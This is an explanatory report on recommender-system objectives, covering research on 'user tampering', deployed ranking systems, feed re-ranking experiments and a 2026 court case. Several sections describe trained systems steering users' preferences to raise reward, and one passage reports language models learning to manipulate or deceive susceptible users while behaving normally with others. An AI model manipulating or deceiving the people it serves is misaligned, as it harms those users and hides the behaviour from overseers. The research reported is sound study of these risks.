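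A real recommender system records users' behaviour but cannot directly observe their preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. What she reads also affects her interests, and therefore her later clicks, so a system can raise its future reward by changing interests it cannot measure directly.

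Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations do not affect preferences. The two-step system in the example meets this definition, because it would show only mild posts to a user whose preferences could not change. The one-step system that found outrage by chance does not meet it.

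### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an ordinary algorithm would discover tampering. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Their system recommended 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, to a simulated user. There were five kinds of user. The "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%.

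With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, when they had become more left-wing, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose views it could not shift, what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with simulated users whose click rates did not occur in training.

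Tampering with a user's preferences can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If right-wing articles could raise that user's click rate to the ceiling, it would be worth showing as many as 16 of them first. In practice the advantage was small. A crude rule that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training still settled on tampering every time they repeated it. The small advantage also means that a company that knew about the problem might be able to avoid it while losing few clicks.

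The result depends on the assumption that articles from the other side polarize people. Some research supports this, but in the 2020 Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded posts, people also saw more posts from the other side, and their polarization did not change. The method might not work in a real system.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting γ to 0 can fail to prevent tampering. In one test, a system repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. With γ at 0 the system should always defect, and under the basic training method it almost always did.

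Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate did better on later rounds and survived, so large populations often learned to cooperate. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without the copying. Its current choice was usually the same as its last one, so it credited the current choice with rewards that the last one had produced.

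Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site, where a system predicted which article each user would click on. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further. The extra drift appeared only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak system could pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail. The researchers tried moving each copy of the system to a different set of users at every step, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

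Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a ranker on real users and keep the one that gets the most engagement. A two-week test favours any version that changes users in ways that increase their engagement within two weeks, even if every version optimises only for the next click. Choosing among a few versions is a weak form of selection, though, and engineers usually know how the versions differ.

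### Predicting a shift and penalizing it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for a company to detect harmful shifts in users' preferences before releasing a system. The company first trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's preferences at every step and how a given feed would change them. The company can then run a new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

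The next problem is deciding which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, the preferences a user started with and those the user would have developed with a feed of random items. They asked how much a person with the baseline preferences would value the items that the changed user chose. If the changed user likes those items and a person with the baseline preferences would not, the recommender has probably changed the user's preferences a lot.

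They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table gives average totals per user.

| | Trained on the next response | Trained on the long term | Long term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
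| Value by random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement got 31% more engagement than the one trained for the next response, by driving users towards one set of tastes. Their eventual choices were worth nothing by their original standards. The next-response system pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

The third system added both baseline scores to the objective, with the same weight as engagement. It kept users much closer to the baselines. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is 30%, and companies care about changes of half a percent. The loss in a real system could be far smaller, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

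A second version of the system trained only on the neural network's estimates of how users change, and it did almost as well on the three measures combined (15.5, against 16.1 with perfect knowledge). This is the more encouraging result, because it suggests that a company may not need perfect knowledge of how its users change. However, the network still relied on a known rule for how preferences turn into choices, and nobody has such a rule for real people.

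### What companies have built

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early system, a neural network that YouTube trained by reinforcement learning to pick from millions of videos. The network was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate ranker decided which of the nominated videos people saw. The network's reward reflected users' activity in the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation.

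One improvement to the recommender's training, a better way of learning to recommend several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. The old and new versions had the same reward and horizon, so this gain doesn't measure the value of looking ahead. Another improvement left viewing time about the same but increased the number of videos people watched by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment", though they had not asked any users.

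*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-week test on YouTube's homepage. For some visitors, the ranking used an estimate of engagement over a number of days instead of the usual estimate of immediate engagement. These visitors spent more time watching per session than others. In the paper's simulation, where better videos kept users watching for longer, the systems that optimised for long-term engagement recommended higher-quality videos than the short-term one. Optimising for long-term engagement can therefore favour good content over clickbait, if good content brings people back.

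YouTube has continued in this direction. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the company uses to turn predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos optimized for long-term satisfaction.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained at Pinterest on simulated visits, using the company's existing model to predict how users would react. In a live test on a video platform, the system increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The simulation updates the user's recent reactions during a visit but keeps the summary of their general interests fixed. The system could therefore learn to exploit a passing mood, but it could not learn from the simulation that it could change a lasting interest.

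In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender at the Russian company VK and tested it only on recorded data. They also point out that some deployed systems described as reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, mainly learn to agree with an existing ranking model and do not optimize long-term reward.

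Other companies train recommenders for longer-term outcomes without full reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranker that also predicts whether people will come back to posts they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on return visits rose by about 1%. When training its recommender, Netflix gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that have been associated with long-term satisfaction, according to *GenRec* (2026). Its engineers found this easier to run than reinforcement learning. Spotify has gone furthest, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), with one model that predicts whether a listener will try an item and another that forecasts how strong a habit the listener will form.

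| System | What earns reward | How far ahead it counts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube video nominator, 2018 | clicks, watch time and other activity | 4–10 hours |
| YouTube homepage test, 2019 | engagement | a number of days that YouTube did not publish |
| Pinterest reinforcement learning, 2025 | weighted sum of predicted reactions | one visit |
| Pinterest return visits, 2025 | coming back to saved posts | 1–7 days |
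| VK music, 2026 | a like, plus a tenth of the share of the track played | one session, with γ at 0.9 |
| Spotify | listening habits | months |

Most of these horizons are too short for a system to gain reward from the slow changes of opinion that worry critics. At VK's discount factor, the hypothetical outrage strategy would increase the system's reward only if about eight tracks were enough to change the listener.

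Gains in retention have also been small. The Chinese video app Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to estimate the value of relationships between viewers and creators, and tested it on 20% of the users of its short-video feed. Weekly retention rose by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). Even among a billion people, 0.021% is 210,000, fewer than the millions of additional active users that the paper equates with this gain.

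### Whether a real feed has learned to do this

No published field study appears to show a deployed system steering users' preferences because the change would improve its later results. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The live tests since then report engagement and retention, which rise whether a system finds better videos or makes users easier to please.

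The 2023 experiment on X is field evidence that a feed can change people, though the change was apparently accidental. The YouTube audit, published years after the company began using reinforcement learning, found that recommendations led automated accounts to less partisan videos. This is some evidence that the site was not leading people to extremes within a few hours of viewing.

A company could test for steering in two stages. First, it would give one group of users the long-term system and another the short-term one for several months, then switch both groups to the same feed. If the groups still chose different things, the system had changed them. Second, it would retrain the long-term system on simulated users whose preferences cannot change, and check which recommendations it no longer made. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, those recommendations are tampering. Pinterest already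 trains on simulated users, so a large platform should be able to carry out the second stage. That stage could reveal only the kinds of change that the simulation includes.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Krueger and colleagues warned that the same incentive can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because a system can get better feedback by changing the people who give it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models to get approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded it, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

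A milder version then appeared in a real product, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it excessively flattering. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. The episode suggests that rewarding approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to change what its users wanted.

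### Telling manipulation from learning

A recommender system can shift people's preferences by introducing them to jazz or by leading them to enjoy insults about immigrants. A ban on all preference shifts would also prohibit education. But if the system's objective doesn't account for these shifts, the system can get a perfect score by replacing people's wishes with ones that are easier to satisfy.

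Neither of Carroll and colleagues' baselines is enough to determine which shifts are harmful. They call the user's starting preferences a very crude standard, since people often change their minds. Ideally, they would compare against how a person's tastes would develop if the person could see and absorb everything available. A random feed is only a rough substitute. It would seldom play jazz, so a listener's new taste for jazz would look like a harmful shift. A random feed also depends on what people have posted. If writers have become angrier to suit an engagement ranking, a random selection of their posts will be angry too, and a user's drift towards anger will be counted as natural.

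Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition needs no baseline because it depends on why the system made a recommendation. The jazz fan's case falls outside it if the system simply expected a click. But the definition covers a service that recommends a podcast because it may become a weekly habit, and it also covers a good music teacher, since both exploit a person's capacity to change. It doesn't cover a one-step ranker that makes people bitter by accident. Krueger and colleagues' approach, which removes the incentive to change users, has the same gap. They prefer it to rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

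Asking users whether they approve of being changed does not fully solve the problem either. The future jazz fan does not yet know what they would be agreeing to, and users who are asked afterwards may approve of whatever changed them.

A more practical test is whether users would object to the influence if they knew about it. A listener would probably not mind learning that a music service had tried to get them into jazz, but a left-wing reader would probably mind learning that a feed had shown them right-wing articles to make them angrier and so more likely to click later. To apply this test, a company has to find out why its system recommends what it does, which engagement figures alone don't show.

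## Re-ranking feeds from outside: tests of other objectives

A company can test a new objective on its own users at any time, but outsiders have seldom been able to. In 2020 Meta would not let academics test rankings of their own design, and the 2023 experiment on X could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, observe that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. Some researchers have worked without that collaboration by changing the feed after it leaves the company's servers.

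### Changing the feed in the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. Volunteers can install a browser extension that intercepts the reply before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server. A program there scores the posts and returns them in a new order, and the volunteer sees what looks like an ordinary feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is a practical guide to such experiments. The team has also released its code for anyone to use, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*.

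The extension does not work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It also re-ranks posts that the platform has already picked, often for engagement, so it tests a new objective on top of the old one. Some experiments add posts from elsewhere to reduce this problem.

### Demoting partisan hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used the method in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes it in detail. All participants were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political.

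A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of politicized facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. In the first three days, when the extension changed nothing, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

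For the next seven days, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarizing posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares each altered feed with its control group.

| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
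|---|---|---|
| Polarizing posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues equate a shift of this size with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for people who saw fewer polarizing posts and 0.2 to 4.8 for people who saw more. That imprecision may be why a 23% increase in these posts appears to have cooled people about as much as a 91% cut warmed them.

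The anger and sadness scores come from short questions that appeared in the feed. Facebook's 2012 experiment only counted emotional words in people's posts, so these scores are better evidence that ranking changes how people feel. The feelings seem to have passed quickly, since the groups did not differ significantly when the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the whole week.

The 2020 experiments on Facebook were much larger and found no effect on polarization. One reason for the difference may be that politics made up 32% of what the X participants saw, against about 7% for the median Facebook user. The extension also targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas a chronological feed or one without reshares changes many other things too. Finally, Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people after only a week, so they may have measured an effect that fades.

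Demoting these posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. People who saw fewer polarizing posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, which would matter a great deal to a company.

### Ranking by agreement across a divide

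Another approach, bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide value. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Users write notes that add context to a post, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues described the algorithm in 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch.

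At its core is a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program looks for the set of numbers that best fits all the ratings, without any information about who is left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. The program also penalizes large helpfulness scores more strongly than large viewpoints or slants, so a note gets little credit for good ratings that shared politics can explain. In the basic version, X displays a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

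Suppose 80% of raters are on the left, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20% are on the right, with −1. The baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

| | Left's rating | Right's rating | Plain average | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

A plain average would favour note A because the left has more raters. The formula attributes the disagreement over note A to its slant, so only note B passes 0.4.

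Requiring agreement from both sides makes it hard for one side to prevail just by outnumbering the other, but a correct note fails if one side refuses to accept it. Most proposed notes never get enough agreement, and notes on the most divisive claims are likely to have the most trouble getting it. Collecting ratings also takes time, so a false post may have spread widely before its note appears. Both sides can also agree on a note that is wrong.

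The formula works best when disagreement runs along one line. In a country with five parties, or one divided by both class and religion, a single viewpoint number will miss some of the divisions. A group could also manipulate the formula by siding with its opponents on notes it doesn't care about. This would give its members a false viewpoint number, and their votes could then make a partisan note appear to have support from both sides.

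The idea is harder to apply to a whole feed because people rarely rate ordinary posts for helpfulness. A platform can look for posts that both sides like, and Meta has used such a signal to rank comments. A platform can also use a language model to predict what each side would think of a post.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses, along with several other objectives, in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Each of the 9,386 Americans in the sample got one of five rankers or, in the control group, the platform's usual order. Three of the rankers came from a competition judged by academics. The organizers chose the other two, which use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the experiment.

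- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect or curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also moved items down for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that might surprise a partisan, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
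- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person had been seeing, up to 15% of the feed.

The second ranker has a value model much like X's, except that its terms describe the post instead of the reader's likely response:

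score = average bridging quality − ½ × average manipulative quality − ½ × average toxicity

"Manipulative" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, outrage and alienation. These qualities are proxies too, and Stray and colleagues dropped one of them, nuance, from both Jigsaw rankers because its classifier was mostly picking out long comments.

The main outcome was an index of affective polarization. It combined the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party with the gap in how comfortable they felt having friends from each. The table shows differences from the control group, with an asterisk marking results significant at the 5% level.

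| | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Across all five rankers, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to the rise in polarization over two and a half years. They also call it similar to the 2.1-degree change in the earlier X experiment, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. Here, roughly half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party,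 which is less desirable than feeling warmer towards the other.

Diverse Approval is the ranker closest in principle to Community Notes, but it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. This may be due to chance, since the differences between rankers are small compared with the margins of error. It may also reflect the language model's predictions about Republicans and Democrats, which nobody had systematically checked against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

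### How solid the result is

Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, and three changed: polarization, time on the platforms and user experience. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. The well-being estimate is precise enough to rule out an improvement as large as the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook. The news result is surprising, because even Add News did not make people better at telling true headlines from false.

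The published margin of error implies a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, which would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. The thermometer gap on its own is not significant even at the usual 5% level. The p-value for user experience is about 0.002, so the evidence that the rankers made people's experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

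The experience index was based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and surprising political posts can be unpleasant.

Still, the reduction in polarization does not appear to be a chance result from one ranker. All five estimates are in the same direction, as was the change in the earlier X experiment. The reduction is also consistent with the 2020 results, because the experiment with chronological feeds could have missed an effect this small.

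Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People left at similar rates whichever feed they had, so dropout probably did not create the effect, but those who stayed may respond differently from those who left. To recruit participants, the team screened more than 250,000 people, spent over $400,000 and, by its own account, more or less exhausted the American market-research industry for a few weeks.

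The extension reached only a small part of most people's scrolling. Participants averaged less than nine minutes a day on the three sites in that browser, although half of them reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect from changing phone feeds as well. They also expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed and politicians and journalists adapted, which their experiment could not test.

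Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the changes began, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which is not statistically significant. The method may therefore have less effect on Facebook and Reddit, but this group is too small to tell.

### What it would cost a platform

The paper's subtitle claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". It reports that, across all the rankers, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Because people spent little time on the sites in that browser to begin with, these changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Facebook would probably regard a 7% drop as a serious loss.

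The reported averages may also describe only two of the five rankers, since they almost match the paper's separate figures for the two Jigsaw rankers combined. A simple average of all five would be about 0.13 minutes more on X and 0.29 minutes less on Facebook. If the reported averages do cover only two rankers, the gain for X is smaller than the abstract suggests.

The individual results still show that reducing polarization need not drive people away from X. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization and increased daily time there by almost half a minute. X's own ranking evidently did not maximize these people's desktop use, so the company might gain from trying something similar.

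Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have larger effects at first. A meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. The improvement came mostly from one-off exercises, whose effects may not last, whereas a ranking change can stay in place for years.

### Language models as rankers

Both experiments depended on language models or similar classifiers to judge what a post expresses. With such classifiers, a platform can rank posts by almost any quality that someone can describe in words. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used them to build feeds around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory lists 19 values, including achievement, caring and pleasure, and describes which of them tend to conflict.

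A language model labels the values that each post expresses. Each value has a positive or negative weight based on the user's priorities, and the system combines the weights and labels into a score for each post. In one experiment with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another, 250 people set the weights directly and watched their X feeds change.

Participants then saw the new feed and X's original side by side, without labels, and tried to identify which one reflected their values. They could tell the two apart, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Random shuffling would also score about 0, so this result shows only that the feeds were very different. The recognition test is more informative,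 but it does not show that people were better off with a feed they recognized as caring or adventurous.

A language model can also rank posts from a written instruction alone, and the wording of that instruction matters a great deal. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models people's YouTube histories and the 30 videos that YouTube suggested next. One instruction asked only for a ranking that suited the person's history. Another also asked the model to include a wider range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos.

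The main analysis covered right-leaning viewing histories. With the plain instruction, all three models moved videos that shared the viewer's politics towards the top. Two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos for viewers who had already watched such material. The table shows the probability that a video of this kind outranked one that was not, which would be 0.5 in a random order.

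| | YouTube's order | Plain instruction | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The added instructions removed much of the improvement in matching people's interests, but the new order was still at least as relevant as YouTube's own. GPT-5.6 Sol did not promote extreme videos even with the plain instruction. It also declined almost every request to favour partisan content openly, so its safety training may have played a part. A company could therefore change what its feed promotes by switching models, even with the same instruction.

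A much simpler method, which ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the viewing history, scored 0.68, so this tendency is not unique to language models. Any system that closely matches its recommendations to what people have watched will tend to give viewers of extreme videos more of them.

No one watched videos from these re-ranked lists, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have clicked on them. The labels are also rough. Human judges found that more than a third of the videos the classifier flagged as conspiratorial or extreme were neither, and the judges often disagreed with each other. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that writing the instruction is a choice of values, not a neutral default.

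### Whether depolarizing people is manipulation

Researchers designed most of these rankers to change how people feel about their political opponents. A user who never asked for that might fairly call it manipulation. The rankers do not tamper with users by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because they would order posts the same way even if nobody's feelings could change, but the people who selected the rankers hoped they would change feelings.

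No feed is neutral, but that common defense of re-ranking would excuse almost any ranking, including one that promoted the owner's party. Undoing a platform's amplification of certain posts is different from suppressing them. In the 2023 Twitter audit, cutting hostile posts by about a quarter would have returned them to their level in the chronological feed. Piccardi's extension cut exposure to polarizing posts by 91%, which goes well beyond undoing the ranking's effect.

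Chenyan Jia, one of the team's leaders, told Northeastern Global News that they had avoided removing posts because of possible "censorship concerns". That choice matters in principle, because a determined reader could scroll down and find the demoted posts, but it makes little difference to an author who loses nine-tenths of their audience.

Choosing what to demote is also a political decision. Opposition to bipartisanship is one of the eight attitudes on Piccardi's list, but compromise is sometimes wrong. A post had to express four of the eight to be demoted, and an abolitionist pamphlet from the 1850s might well have met that threshold. Stray's second ranker lowers a post's score for moral outrage, so a Rohingya refugee's account of the army's killings could rank below a friendly post about gardening.

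Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. They argue that partisan hostility can weaken democratic norms and lead to violence, though they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for this. Their experiment slightly reduced hostility but did not detectably change support for partisan violence. The case for depolarizing feeds is weaker because it relies so heavily on a score for warmth.

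### Who may choose

Letting users choose would meet much of the objection. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues designed their value controls partly to give users that choice, and they point to Bluesky, a rival to X where people can subscribe to feeds that others have built. But few people use such controls, so whoever sets the default still decides for nearly everyone, and the people who choose a calmer political feed may be those who need it least. The researchers also recognize that a company or government could use the same technology to force its values on people.

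Bridging-based ranking promotes posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other, so no official has to rule on which opinions are acceptable. Someone must still decide which divide counts and how much agreement is enough, and a small minority with a just complaint may struggle to win approval from both of the larger camps.

Before setting the default ranker, a platform could describe a candidate and its purpose plainly to a random sample of users, let them try it for a few weeks, and ask whether they wanted to keep it. Add News would be a good test because, of the five rankers, it had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the largest decline in user experience. The people who read the feed are best placed to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

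## The Los Angeles verdict and the EU case against TikTok

Platforms have mostly set their own defaults, but in 2026 courts and regulators began to force changes. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through the design of Instagram and YouTube. In November the European Commission accused TikTok of breaking EU law in how it ranks its "For You" feed. The Commission's case bears more directly on the choice of a ranking objective because it concerns how TikTok picks videos, whereas the jury heard mainly about features that keep people on an app, such as autoplay.

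### What the jury decided

The plaintiff, Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the verdict. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, though KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts her starting age for Instagram at 11. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She sued in 2023 for negligence and failure to warn. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial.

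Kaley's lawyers blamed the design of the apps rather than particular posts, because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In a ruling before the trial, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) accepted that Meta could argue to the jury that the content Kaley viewed had caused her injuries. But Judge Carolyn Kuhl found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether features that drew Kaley into compulsive viewing had been a substantial factor in her injuries.

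The jury saw internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping children. One said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, reported by KIOS, children aged 11 were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Mark Lanier, Kaley's lead lawyer, confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg said the company had since changed its approach, and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One possible answer comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, in which people who underestimate how long they will scroll can keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off.

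Jurors heard from addiction specialists and from people who had treated Kaley about the cause of her illness. Victoria Burke, her therapist in 2019, said that activity on social media could "make or break her mood". The companies pointed to abuse at home, trouble at school and learning disabilities, and argued that Kaley had used the apps to cope. They also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor, not whether it was the sole cause. That is a reasonable question for a court, but nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, so the answer depends on judgement in a way that the result of a randomized trial does not.

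After nine days of deliberation, a majority of jurors held both companies liable. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which made Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. On 9 June Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Both companies have appealed, with YouTube doing so in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

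### How much of the case concerned ranking

Accounts of the trial differ on whether ranking was at issue. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists recommendation systems that select material to hold a user's attention among the features the plaintiff attacked. *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) mentions endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications in its summary of the pretrial ruling, but not ranking. The jury assessed the design and operation of each platform as a whole, so nobody can tell how much of the $6 million, if any, is for ranking.

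The other features would work on any feed, including a chronological one. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and notifications bring people back after they have left. There is some experimental evidence that such features matter. Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied 76 Netflix users and found that they watched less per day and per session with autoplay off, without any change being needed in the programmes on offer.

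Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, doubts that design and content can be separated. He argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations if every post were a video of paint drying. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* replies that a feed can encourage overuse through its form, like a slot machine, whatever the posts contain. Masnick's example shows that the features need interesting content to do any harm, but they could still add to that harm if people watched the same videos for longer with autoplay than without it.

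No similar comparison is possible for ranking, because changing the ranking changes which videos people see. Kuhl repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content. Under that instruction, it is far easier for a plaintiff to explain how autoplay caused harm than how a ranking objective did.

### The evidence on teenagers

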